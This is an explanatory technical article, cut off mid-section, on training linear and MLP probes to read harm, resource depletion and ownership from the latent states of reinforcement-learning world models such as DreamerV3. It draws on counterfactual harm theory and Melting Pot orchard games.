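# Probing the latent states of reinforcement-learning world models for harm, resource depletion and ownership

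## What is a recurrent world model, and how is it probed?

Some reinforcement-learning agents learn an internal simulator of their surroundings and use it to choose actions. This simulator is called a world model, and its latent state is the vector of numbers that summarises the situation at one moment. For example, such an agent might pick apples in a simulated orchard alongside several others, earning a point for each apple. The trees regrow fruit only while enough apples remain on them, agents that collide hurt each other, and some of the fruit lies in baskets that other agents filled. Does the agent's latent state encode that a neighbour was just hurt, that the orchard is being depleted, or that the apple within reach belongs to another agent?

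A researcher can test this by training a probe, a second and much smaller model, to predict each of these facts from the latent state alone. Hardly anyone has done this for harm, depletion or ownership. Most published probes of world models predict positions, velocities and other physical quantities, so to answer the orchard question we have to start with how a latent state is formed and what it means to read one.

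### Acting on partial information

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training an agent by trial and error. At each step the agent receives an observation, picks an action and gets a reward, which is a single number. The rule that turns what the agent has received into an action is its policy. Training searches for a policy with a high expected return, the sum of future rewards with later ones discounted:

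$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2025), $\gamma = 0.99$, so a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17. The value of a state is the expected return from that state under a given policy.

In many environments the observation leaves out part of the situation. Murphy's example is a maze where the agent sees only the view ahead, and a picture of a door might come from any of several places. In the orchard, a neighbour lying hurt behind a tree is out of view, and no single frame shows who picked the apples in a basket. In principle the agent should keep a probability distribution, called the belief state, over all the states the world might be in, given everything it has observed and done, and update it by Bayes' rule at every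 step. Computing the belief state exactly is infeasible in all but small problems, so most designers instead use a recurrent neural network, which carries a vector of fixed size from step to step and revises it as observations come in.

Model-free methods learn a policy or value estimates directly from experience. Model-based methods first learn how the environment changes when the agent acts and what rewards follow, then use this model to find a policy. Their main advantage is that the agent can practice inside the model without further interaction with the real environment.

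### The recurrent state-space model

The recurrent state-space model (RSSM) is the design that matters most for the orchard question. *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (2018) introduced it in an agent called PlaNet, and it became the core of the Dreamer agents. The account below follows the description of the third Dreamer agent, DreamerV3, in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023).

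An RSSM's latent state has two parts, a deterministic vector $h_t$ and a stochastic one $z_t$. The first comes from the previous latent state and the previous action $a_{t-1}$:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$$

Here $f$ is a recurrent network. Since $h_t$ depends on $h_{t-1}$, which depends on $h_{t-2}$, it can in principle carry traces of anything that has happened in the episode. The network then produces two distributions over the stochastic part:

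$$\text{prior: } \hat{z}_t \sim p(\hat{z}_t \mid h_t) \qquad\qquad \text{posterior: } z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)$$

The prior is a forecast that the network makes before the observation $x_t$ arrives. The posterior takes $x_t$ into account. Suppose the agent has just stepped towards a tree where a neighbour stands. The action goes into $h_t$, and from $h_t$ alone the prior might spread its probability over two outcomes, one in which the neighbour moves aside and one in which the two collide. Then the frame comes in, and the posterior shifts most of its weight to whichever happened. (This is a loose way of putting it. Nothing forces individual coordinates of $z_t$ to line up with events a person would name.)

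According to *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (2026), the first Dreamer used continuous latent vectors, and the second and third use discrete ones. In DreamerV3, $z_t$ is a set of categorical variables, each drawn from its own small probability table. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) probed a version with 512 numbers in $h_t$ and 1,024 in $z_t$, so a probe that reads both gets 1,536 inputs at each time step.

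Three further networks, known as heads, read the pair $(h_t, z_t)$. One reconstructs the observation, one predicts the reward $r_t$, and one predicts a flag $c_t$ that is 1 if the episode continues and 0 if it ends. The training loss adds up three terms at every step:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t \left( \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}} + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}} \right)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} = -\ln p(x_t \mid z_t, h_t) - \ln p(r_t \mid z_t, h_t) - \ln p(c_t \mid z_t, h_t)$$

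$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}} = \max\big(1, \text{KL}[\,\text{sg}(q) \,\|\, p\,]\big) \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}} = \max\big(1, \text{KL}[\,q \,\|\, \text{sg}(p)\,]\big)$$

The prediction term penalises the heads for giving low probability to the frame, reward and flag that occurred. The other two terms compare the posterior $q$ with the prior $p$ using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. The symbol sg, for "stop gradient", holds its argument fixed during the update. The dynamics term holds the posterior fixed and moves the prior, which is the forecast, towards it. The representation term, which has a tenth of the weight, holds the prior fixed instead, so that the posterior becomes easier to forecast.

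Without a floor, the network could satisfy those two terms with a latent state that contains almost nothing, because such a state is very easy to predict. The floor of 1 nat (about 1.44 bits) guards against this by switching both terms off once the divergence is small, after which only the prediction term shapes the network. The loss doesn't include harm or ownership, so the latent state can come to encode them only if they help with frames, rewards, endings or forecasts.

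### Imagined rollouts

Once the prior forecasts reasonably well, the model can produce an imagined rollout, a sequence of future latent states generated without new observations. In training, the rollout starts from the latent state of some moment in the agent's stored experience. At each step, a policy network, the actor, picks an action, and the recurrent network computes the next $h$. The prior then supplies a $\hat{z}$ in place of the missing posterior, the heads predict a reward and a continuation flag, and the cycle repeats. In DreamerV3, the rollout runs for 16 steps.

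A second network, the critic, learns to predict the return from each latent state, which covers whatever lies beyond the sixteenth step. Its targets work backwards from the end of the rollout:

$$\hat{G}_t = r_t + \gamma c_t \left[ \lambda \hat{G}_{t+1} + (1-\lambda)\, v_t \right]$$

where $v_t$ is the critic's own estimate and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how far to trust that estimate over the rewards further along the rollout. At the last step, where no further rewards are available, the target is the critic's estimate itself. The actor then shifts towards actions whose return beat the critic's estimate, with a small bonus for staying random enough to explore. DreamerV3 sets $\gamma$ to 0.997. At that rate an apple 1,000 steps away counts for about a twentieth of an apple now, which gives some idea of how lightly the slow death of an orchard can weigh.

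When the agent plays in the real environment, the actor samples an action based on the current $(h_t, z_t)$, without lookahead. Dreamer is convenient to probe because the policy has no other input, so anything it responds to must be encoded in those 1,536 numbers.

*Mastering Memory Tasks with World Models* (Samsami, Zholus and colleagues, 2024) replaces Dreamer's recurrent network with a state-space layer that has a longer memory. The modified model passes $h_t$ only to the heads and carries a separate hidden vector $x_t$ (not the observation in the equations above) from step to step. In tasks that depend on memory, policy learning could fail when the actor received $(z_t, h_t)$ but worked when it received $(z_t, x_t)$. The two vectors can therefore hold different information, and a probe for who picked which apple might fail on one and succeed on the other.

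The RSSM is still in everyday use. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (November 2026) builds on three variants that share the recurrent dynamics but differ in how they tie the latent state to observations. DreamerV3 reconstructs the image, NE-Dreamer predicts the encoder's embedding of the next frame, and R2-Dreamer matches a linear projection of the latent state to the embedding of the current frame.

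### Other kinds of world model

Several other designs will come up alongside Dreamer.

- IRIS cuts each frame into discrete tokens and trains a transformer, the architecture behind large language models, to predict the tokens that come next.
- DIAMOND generates the next frame by diffusion, which means starting from noise and cleaning it up in stages, and so has no compact recurrent state of the RSSM kind.
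- MuZero plans by tree search with a value-equivalent model, one whose designers train it to get rewards and values right and never ask it to reproduce observations.
- TD-MPC2 also does without reconstruction, and at each step it plans a few moves ahead in latent space, with a learned value standing in for everything later.
- Joint-embedding models such as LeWorldModel, which Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) presented in *LeWorldModel*, learn to predict the embedding of the next frame, with no decoder and no reward.

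That last method has the same trivial solution as the RSSM's divergence terms, since an encoder that maps every frame to one constant vector makes the next vector perfectly predictable. Maes and colleagues prevent this with a second loss term that pushes the embeddings towards a spread-out Gaussian distribution. The Dreamer line has also changed architecture, and Dreamer 4, described in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), uses a transformer both to compress video frames and to predict what follows.

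The model families differ in what a probe can read from their latent states. An RSSM's $h_t$ accumulates history. LeWorldModel's encoder turns a single frame into a vector, and only its predictor takes in several past frames. The encoder's vector therefore cannot contain a fact about the past that left no visible trace in the frame, such as who filled a basket.

### Reading a latent state with a probe

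Probing begins by freezing the world model, so that fitting the probe cannot alter it. The researcher then runs a policy in the simulator and saves two things at every step $i$: the latent state $s_i$ and a label $y_i$ that the simulator supplies. In the orchard the label might be the number of apples left, or a 1 if a neighbour lost health at that step and a 0 if not. For a quantity, the usual linear probe is ridge regression, which looks for weights $w$ and an offset $b$ that minimise

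$$\sum_i \left( y_i - w^\top s_i - b \right)^2 + \alpha \lVert w \rVert^2$$

The penalty $\alpha$ keeps the weights small, which helps when there are many coordinates and they overlap in content. For a yes-or-no fact the counterpart is logistic regression, which turns the same weighted sum into a probability:

$$P(y = 1 \mid s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w^\top s + b)}}$$

The probe has to be scored on data that was not used to fit it. Splitting the data randomly by frame would put near-copies of the training examples in the test set, because neighbouring frames of an episode are nearly identical. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider collected 1,000 episodes of 100 steps per environment and split them by whole episodes, using 80% for fitting and 20% for testing. They gathered the data with a random policy, because a trained controller visits a narrower range of states, and later repeated their main analyses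 on the controllers' own trajectories. The choice of policy would also matter in the orchard, because an agent that rarely collides with anyone yields few examples of harm for the probe to learn from.

Take four held-out moments, with 2, 4, 6 and 8 apples left, and a probe that predicts 3, 4, 6 and 7. The standard score for a quantity is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

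where $\hat{y}_i$ is the prediction and $\bar{y}$ the average label, here 5. The probe's squared errors add up to 2, and those of always answering 5 add up to 20, so $R^2$ is 0.9. A perfect probe scores 1 and the constant answer scores 0. There is no lower limit: a probe that got the order backwards, with 8, 6, 4 and 2, would score −3. Such numbers do turn up. In *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026), a linear probe for the state of a block-pushing task reached 0.90 on LeWorldModel and −6.14 on a variant trained without the term that prevents collapse. Some papers hide the negative range. *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model* (2026), which fits ridge regressions to Dreamer's latent state among others, reports anything below zero as zero.

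Suppose a neighbour was hurt only at the last of the four moments. A probe that always outputs "unhurt" has an accuracy (share of correct answers) of 75%, even though it misses the only event of interest. The chance level, which is the score available without using the latent state, is therefore 75% rather than 50%. If harm occurred once in a hundred moments, chance would be 99%. One remedy is balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on the hurt cases and the accuracy on the unhurt ones. A constant answer then scores 50%, however rare the event is.

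A baseline can also come from a probe trained on shuffled labels, which leave no real relation to learn. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider trained such a control and expressed every other probe's error as a percentage of the control's. With this kind of baseline, a fact counts as decodable if a stated class of probe predicts it on held-out data better than the baseline does. A decoding score cannot show whether the agent's behaviour depends on the fact.

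Probing results need to state the class of probe, because one class may detect a property in a latent state that another misses. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the state's coordinates. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) probe adds one or more hidden layers. *When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (2026) uses 128 hidden units, and Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider use two layers of 128 and 64. Suppose one coordinate is +1 if our agent picked a certain apple and −1 if the neighbour did, and another is +1 if our agent now holds it and −1 if the neighbour does. The apple has changed hands when the signs differ. A linear probe can't detect this from these two coordinates. Whatever the weights, the scores of the two "changed hands" cases add up to the same total as the scores of the two "unchanged" cases, so the first pair can't both lie above a threshold while the second pair lies below it.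 An MLP probe can detect the change with a few hidden units.

Researchers often fit both linear and MLP probes and compare the results. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) treats a good linear score as a sign that the latent space represents a quantity directly. If mainly the MLP can recover the quantity, the paper treats it as entangled with others. In a simple two-room navigation task, the paper's new training target made the linear probe perform worse and the MLP probe perform better. However, an MLP probe's extra layers may compute something that the world model itself never computed.

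The experimenter must also choose which latent states to give the probe. For Dreamer, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider used $h_t$ together with the posterior's probabilities, which avoids sampling noise. For LeWorldModel on images, they added a probe that reads three consecutive vectors, because a single vector covers so little time. A probe can also read imagined states. In *StarWM*, Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2026) built a test world in which a coloured shape appears over video backgrounds. They probed the RSSM's latent state for colour, shape and size just after a frame came in, and again after 15 further steps of imagination without frames. The same design would suit the orchard, where one could probe for the number of apples left now and the number left after 15 imagined steps of picking.

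## What would a probe for harm, depletion or ownership have to read?

The simulator has to count the remaining apples to run the game, so it can label every moment with that number. It has no variable for harm, depletion or ownership. To label these, a researcher has to write a function that computes them from base facts, which are the physical and historical facts the simulator tracks, such as an agent's health, the number of apples left or who picked an apple first.

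Harm, depletion and ownership depend on quite different information, and the current frame may show none of it. On the most widely accepted account, whether an action did harm depends on what would have happened otherwise. Whether a harvest depletes the orchard depends on what happens later. Who owns an apple depends on what happened earlier and on a rule about what that history entitles anyone to.

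### Harm

The simplest label for harm is 1 whenever a neighbour's health falls and 0 otherwise. It requires no moral theory, but it doesn't distinguish a neighbour who fell out of a tree from one our agent rammed. Most philosophers of harm start from the counterfactual comparative account, on which an action harms someone if and only if they would have been better off had the agent not performed it.

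Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned this account into a quantity. For discrete outcomes it reads

$$h(a, x, y) = \sum_{y^*} P(Y_{\bar{a}} = y^* \mid a, x, y)\, \max\{0,\; U(\bar{a}, x, y^*) - U(a, x, y)\}$$

Here $a$ is the action the agent took, $x$ the context and $y$ the outcome. The formula compares $a$ with a default action $\bar{a}$, and $y^*$ ranges over the outcomes the default might have produced. $U$ measures how well off the affected person is. The maximum discards alternatives in which that person would have been worse off, and a matching formula for benefit counts those instead.

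Suppose our agent rams a neighbour, whose health drops from 10 to 7. A third agent was about to ram the same neighbour and do the same damage, but turns away because its target has moved. If the default action is "stand still", the neighbour would have ended up at 7 anyway, so the harm is $\max\{0, 7-7\} = 0$, although the "health fell" label is 1. If the third agent would have missed one time in five, the expected harm is $0.8 \times 0 + 0.2 \times 3 = 0.6$.

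Logged outcomes can't supply this label, as a medical example from Richens and colleagues shows. Half the patients with a certain disease die if nobody treats them. A mild drug cures 60% and does nothing for the rest, while a strong drug cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have a recovery rate of 80%. But everyone who dies on the mild drug would have died anyway, so its expected harm is 0. Half of the people the strong drug kills would have lived without it, so its expected harm is 0.1. Calculating this difference in harm requires a causal model of the disease.

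For a game, the simulator is the causal model. The researcher can save its state just before the collision, replay from there with the default action and the same random draws, and compare the neighbour's health in the two runs. They still have to decide when to compare. One step after the collision, the neighbour in the replay still has 10 health and the harm is 3. A few steps later, the third agent has arrived and the harm is 0.

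Many people would say that our agent harmed the neighbour regardless of who was coming next. Richens and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which Alice robs Bob moments before Eve would have done so. To recover the intuitive verdict, they hold fixed the fact that Eve did nothing and ask how Bob would have fared without Alice. This gives the direct harm of the robbery. Its total harm is zero, because Eve would otherwise have robbed him. But if Alice shoots Bob to spare him from being tortured to death, they consider total harm the relevant quantity, even though the two cases can have the same causal structure.

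Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, build the holding-fixed step into the definition itself. On their account an action harms a person if

1. the person's utility in the actual outcome is below a default utility $d$, and
2. the action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

"Caused" is a technical term here. The test for it swaps the action and may hold some other facts at their actual values. Beckers and colleagues also define strict harm, which further requires that the alternative would not really have led to something worse. The table applies the labels to four events in the orchard, with "stand still" as the default action and full health, 10, as the default utility.

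| Event | Health fell? | Counterfactual harm (total) | Beckers and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Our agent rams a neighbour, who drops from 10 to 7 | Yes | 3 | Strict harm |
| The same, but a third agent was about to do equal damage | Yes | 0 | Strict harm |
| Our agent shoves a neighbour clear of a blow that would have cost 6 health; the shove costs 3 | Yes | 0 (benefit of 3) | Harm, not strict |
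| Our agent eats an apple that would have raised a neighbour's health from 7 to 9 | No | 2 | Strict harm |

The last row depends heavily on the default. If the neighbour had no claim to the apple, it seems odd to say that our agent did harm by eating it, when it only failed to benefit the neighbour. Taking "eat the apple" as the default action, or a health of 7 as the default utility, removes the harm. In an example from Beckers and colleagues, a customer who leaves no tip harms the waiter only in a country where waiters can count on tips, although the actions and payoffs are the same elsewhere.

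The two groups disagree about whether the default should be an action or a level of utility. Beckers and colleagues object to default actions with the case of a doctor who follows the guidelines and prescribes a drug, and the patient has a rare and terrible reaction to it. If following the guidelines is the default, the doctor took the default action and the harm is zero. Richens and colleagues would use "no treatment" as the default in a similar case, which correctly gives a positive harm but means adjusting the default to fit the verdict.

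Beckers and colleagues give a counterexample to their own definition of harm, in which a soldier is drowning. One sniper will shoot him if his officer attempts a rescue, and another will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank and the soldier dies. The officer harmed him by their definition, because a rescue would have saved him if we hold fixed the fact that the first sniper never fired, even though nothing the officer could have done would have kept him alive.

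The counterfactual formula is more practical for labelling thousands of frames, because each label takes one replay per default, or a batch of replays if chance plays a part. The rival definition requires a search over alternative actions and over sets of facts to hold fixed. Beckers and colleagues concede that this search is intractable in general but expect real cases to involve few variables, though a crowded orchard may involve many.

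These labels leave out intent. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes that an agent intended an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action been guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. If a man burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys a neighbour's car in the process, he intended the payout but not the loss of the car. Labelling intended harm would therefore require facts about the agent's objective as well as about the orchard.

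### Depletion

A harvest that does no lasting damage to a full orchard can destroy a sparse one. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, use a growth rule that shows why. If $R$ units of a resource remain after a round of harvesting, and the environment can hold at most $k$, the next round starts with a stock of

$$S_{t+1} = \min\left(R + 2R\left(1 - \frac{R}{k}\right),\; k\right)$$

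In their game each player takes a share of whatever is there, but the threshold is easier to see with a fixed harvest. Suppose the orchard holds at most 100 apples and eight agents each pick four per round, 32 in all. If they start with 60 apples, they leave 28, which grow back to 68. The next round starts with 83, and every round after that starts with 100. If they start with 50, they leave 18, which grow back to only 48. The next two rounds start with 42 and 27. Since 27 is less than the 32 they pick each round, the agents take every apple and the orchard never recovers. The threshold is 52 apples, because the 20 left after picking grow back to exactly 52.

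The present count can therefore be a poor guide to depletion. If an orchard has 88 apples and the agents pick 60 a round, the next rounds start with 68, then 24, then none. If another has 60 apples and the agents pick 32 a round, it gradually grows back to full. A probe that read the number of apples perfectly would rank these two orchards in the wrong order.

A better label would be 1 if the stock runs out within some number of rounds when everyone keeps picking as they do now. The simulator can compute it by running forward from the saved state. Because the label depends on what the agents' policies will do in the future, it can change even when the trees don't, for example when a greedy agent joins the group.

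Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, offer a shortcut that needs no simulation. In their game the remaining stock multiplies by a factor $\rho$ each round, up to the capacity $k$, and the game ends if the stock falls below a minimum (5 units, for example). With $n$ agents, they define the sustainable harvest per agent as

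$$\psi = \max\left(\frac{\rho S - k}{n\rho},\; 0\right)$$

With eight agents, a full stock of 100 and $\rho = 2$, this comes to 6.25 each. At a stock of 60 it falls to 1.25 each, or 10 in total. If the agents still took 6.25 each, they would leave 10 units, which would double to 20, too few for another such harvest.

However, this threshold is based on returning the stock to full capacity, which is a stricter standard than avoiding collapse. A total harvest of 20 from a stock of 60 is twice the sustainable amount by the formula, but the remaining 40 units still double to 80. A label based on $\psi$ would mark that harvest as excessive even though the stock grew. Faulkner and colleagues also draw $\rho$ at random between 1 and 3 each round, so nobody can know in advance whether a given harvest is safe. The label would have to be a probability, such as the share of replays that end in collapse.

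Where the apples are can matter as much as how many there are. Melting Pot is a suite of more than 50 multi-agent games built mainly at DeepMind, and one family of them, Commons Harvest, closely resembles our orchard. Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022), in *Melting Pot 2.0*, give its regrowth rule. At each step, a picked apple grows back with a probability that depends on how many apples remain within a radius of 2:

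| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 0.025 | 40 steps |
| 2 | 0.005 | 200 steps |
| 1 | 0.001 | 1,000 steps |
| 0 | 0 | Never |

(The waits assume that the number of apples nearby stays the same.) Twelve apples in a few dense patches will regrow faster than twelve scattered apples that are each the last of their patch. Taking one of those last apples destroys its patch permanently. A player alone in the orchard has no reason to do this until near the end of the game, but when others are around, each player has a reason to take the last apple before someone else does.

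In Clean Up, another Melting Pot game, players damage the apple supply by failing to clean a river. Pollution builds up in the river at a constant rate, and beyond a threshold the apples in a nearby orchard stop growing altogether. To clean the river, a player has to leave the orchard and forgo apples. A label based only on harvesting would miss the cause of the damage, and the river may be out of view of the agents whose latent states we want to probe.

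*SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), which reimplements several of these games to run fast on graphics processors, measures cooperation in Commons Harvest by the number of apples left on the map. But a high count can reflect either good stewardship or needless restraint. In the open version of the game, agents trained to be altruistic left about 38 apples and got a return of about 255, while agents trained on a common reward left 24 apples and got a return of 420. Guo and colleagues explain that altruistic agents may hold back from picking so that others can, and fruit goes to waste.

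### Ownership

Ownership is the hardest of these features to get from the present scene. For example, two agents might stand beside a basket of apples under a tree, Red on the left and Blue on the right. Either one could have picked the apples before the other walked up. The final frame would be identical in both cases, as would all the positions and counts, but if fruit belongs to whoever picks it, the apples would have a different owner in each.

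On an equal mix of the two histories, a probe of a single-frame encoding such as LeWorldModel's can't beat 50% accuracy, while a probe of a recurrent state might. Matched pairs like these would make a good test set because in ordinary play an owner probably tends to stay close to its basket, so a probe could score well there from distances alone, without any information about who picked what.

Memory still isn't enough to determine ownership, because the label depends on both a history and a norm, and the simulator supplies only the history. Even when Red picked all the fruit in the basket, it belongs to Blue if the rule is that fruit belongs to the owner of the tree and the tree is Blue's. If all fruit is common property until somebody eats it, nobody owns the fruit in the basket.

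Work on robots has kept these parts separate. Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2018), in *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*, built a system for a Baxter robot that stores

- the probability that each person owns each object,
- permissions for particular objects, and
- general norms, such as a rule against throwing away anything that somebody owns.

They illustrate the difference with a cleaning robot that reaches for a mug and hears "Don't, that's Casey's!" The remark contains a claim about who owns the mug, a ban on picking it up, and a reason that links the two and might apply to other mugs. Each would need its own label. We may be allowed to use both a tool borrowed from a colleague and a tool that nobody owns, so a probe for permission should treat them alike, but a probe for ownership should distinguish them.

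The robot can also reason backwards from a ban to an owner, using Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{owned} \mid \text{forbidden}) = \frac{P(\text{forbidden} \mid \text{owned})\, P(\text{owned})}{P(\text{forbidden})}$$

Suppose the robot assigns a 30% probability that a photograph belongs to someone, and its rules always forbid throwing away owned things. A person then stops it from throwing the photograph away. If ownership is the only reason for a ban, the probability of ownership rises to 1. If other rules would also protect 20% of unowned objects, the probability of a ban is $0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.2 = 0.44$, and the probability of ownership rises to about 0.68. For objects that nobody has claimed, the robot predicts ownership from position, colour and how recently each person handled them. A probe that relied on these cues could appear to detect ownership better than it does.

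Tan and colleagues hand-coded slots for owners and norms into their system. A world model has no such slots, so it would have to learn any information about owners during training. Theft depends on both the owner and the taker, and a linear probe may miss that combination even where it can read each part.

Some games make ownership visible. In Melting Pot's Territory, players claim walls by painting them in their own colour. The paint dries after 25 steps, and from then on the wall gives its claimant rewards at random, at a rate of 0.01 per step. A probe for a wall's owner could succeed by reading the wall's colour. But players can paint over each other's walls, and the rewards then go to whoever painted last. Someone who thinks the first claim should stand would call some of those walls stolen. That label is harder to probe for, because repainting removes the first claimant's colour from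 the frame.

In Commons Harvest: Closed, a single player can hold the only entrance to a room full of apples. Agapiou and colleagues describe agents excluding others from "their" territory, and the quotation marks are apt because no rule of the game makes the room anyone's. A researcher who labels the occupant as the owner adopts the norm that holding a place by force is enough to own it.

### Where harm labels could come from

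The same games supply base facts for harm. In Clean Up, players can fire a beam that removes whoever it hits for 50 steps. In Territory, a player hit twice is permanently removed and loses all claimed walls. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021), which introduced the suite, notes that Territory players can also permanently destroy walls, making them useless to everyone.

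A beam hit is easy to log, but how much it harms the victim varies. If we measure welfare by reward, losing 50 steps in a rich orchard means missing many apples, while losing them when pollution has stopped all growth may make no difference. A hit therefore doesn't always leave the victim worse off, much as with the collision.

Harm is easiest to quantify in Coins, which is in both suites. Two players collect coins of two colours and get 1 point for any coin, but when one takes a coin of the other's colour, the other loses 2 points. With "leave the coin" as the default action, taking that coin causes an immediate counterfactual harm of 2. But taking a coin is harmful exactly when its colour differs from the player's, so a probe trained to predict harm might only have learned to compare the two colours. Territory isn't among the nine environments of SocialJax, so a study of ownership through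 painted walls would have to use the slower Melting Pot version.

Text games offer labels based on annotators' judgments. Jiminy Cricket (2021) is a set of 25 text adventures in which annotators marked morally significant actions. MACHIAVELLI (2023) provides similar labels for 134 choose-your-own-adventure games, with a language model as the main annotator. These labels cover far more types of wrongdoing than a formula for health or apples, but they contain the annotators' mistakes.

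### Who chooses the label?

Neither group of harm theorists gives a general rule for choosing the default. Richens and colleagues leave the choice to the practitioner, just as a medical researcher has to choose the control treatment for a trial. Beckers and colleagues see this flexibility as a merit because it makes clear what the two sides of a dispute disagree about. On their view, people who disagree about whether a doctor harms a patient in great pain by ending the patient's life may agree on all the facts and differ over the default.

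Their main example is a self-driving car that finds a stationary vehicle in its path and steers into the safety fence, injuring its owner, Bob. The manufacturer considers only two options, hitting the fence or continuing into a worse crash. Given those options, the car harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him. Bob adds a third option, alerting him in time to swerve. If he is right that he could have avoided the crash, the car strictly harmed him. The verdict can therefore depend on who chooses the alternatives, and a company that labels data about its own product has an incentive to leave some out. The orchard requires similar choices, such as how many rounds ahead to look for collapse and whether picking fruit is enough to own it.

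It seems best to probe for the base facts first, then report separately how well a probe predicts each moral label built on them, stating the default, horizon or norm that the label assumes. Readers with other moral views can then recompute the labels. It is still hard to tell which label a latent state fits best, because in most moments of play nobody is near anybody else and all the harm labels are zero. A probe trained on "health fell" could therefore score almost as well on counterfactual harm without any information about what would have happened otherwise. Telling the labels apart requires test sets of cases where they differ, such as collisions in which a third agent was about to do the same damage.

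## What does training make a world model keep or discard?

If two cases in a test set have the same latent state, every probe, linear or not, will give the same output for both, however good the test set is. A single-frame encoding gives the two basket histories the same latent state, and a recurrent model could do the same with two moments that differ only in whether a neighbour is injured.

This is a case of the data processing inequality. Let $y$ be the fact we want, $x$ the history of observations and actions, and $s$ the latent state that the network computes from $x$. Then

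$$I(y; s) \le I(y; x)$$

where $I$, the mutual information, measures how much one variable reveals about another. Computing $s$ can lose information about $y$ but can't add any. A partial loss sets a partial ceiling. If injured and uninjured moments are equally common, and the encoder merges them in 40% of cases and separates them in the rest, the best possible accuracy is $0.6 \times 100\% + 0.4 \times 50\% = 80\%$, however large the probe and however much data it gets.

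The training objective largely determines what information the encoder discards. The main objectives are reconstructing observations, predicting rewards and values, and predicting the model's own future latent states. Many agents combine them. Dreamer, for example, reconstructs frames and predicts rewards.

### Reconstructing observations

A reconstruction loss adds up errors over pixels, so a fact's effect on the loss is roughly proportional to the area it fills and how often it appears. Suppose the only sign of an injury is a red mark on 4 of a frame's 4,096 pixels, and that leaving it out makes each of those pixels wrong by 1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The squared errors add up to 4, about the same as if every pixel in the frame were wrong by 0.03. If the mark appears in only one frame in a hundred, leaving it out adds an average of 0.04 per frame, about the same as an error of 0.003 in every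 pixel. A network with limited capacity may therefore reduce its loss more by reproducing background details such as leaves than by recording the injury.

The bias appears in a controlled experiment in *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026), which trained encoders with latent states of different sizes and probed each one for a hidden signal. When the encoders were trained on reconstruction alone, the probes recovered the signal only if the latent state was nearly as large as the observation. Adding an objective that ties each latent state to the next one made the signal recoverable at every size. Reconstruction also encourages latent states to preserve visual content regardless of its relevance for control, according to *TaskSense* (2026).

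Training can give too little weight even to an object that decides the whole game. In Atari Pong, two players bat a ball back and forth, and the final score runs from −21 to 21. Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, reproduced five agents and froze their world models. They trained a policy from scratch inside each frozen model and tested it in the real game.

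| Agent | Score of the original policy | Score of the policy trained in the frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

When an outside controller played inside the frozen models, the ball sometimes vanished or reversed direction for no reason. The Pong scores come from one training run per agent, but the gap also appears in other games. Of 26 Atari games, policies trained in the frozen models did worse than the original policies in 22 to 26, depending on the agent. This comparison excludes DIAMOND, which required too much compute.

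One explanation Lu and colleagues offer is that the model only has to be right near the agent's current behaviour, because it keeps training on fresh experience. They tested this by freezing the model partway through training, which hurt DreamerV3 and DIAMOND but not Simulus.

They also added a loss that averages the reconstruction error over the ball's pixels alone, so the ball's small size no longer reduces its weight in training. Policies trained on the generated images then scored 5.8 to 12 points higher for four of the five models, though none came close to 21. STORM didn't improve, apparently because its main problem was that it responded poorly to actions.

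These failures appear in generated futures, so the latent state may still contain the ball just after a real frame. But if a model can lose the object that decides every point, it seems more likely to lose a small injury mark that doesn't affect the score. The remedy also requires someone to identify the relevant pixels, which could work for a visible wound but not for a past event, such as Red filling a basket an hour ago.

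### Predicting reward and value

A value-equivalent model doesn't have to reproduce the scene at all. To define it, we need the Bellman operator of a policy $\pi$, which takes any function $v$ that assigns numbers to states and returns

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi[v](s) = \mathbb{E}\big[\, r(s, A) + \gamma\, v(S') \,\big]$$

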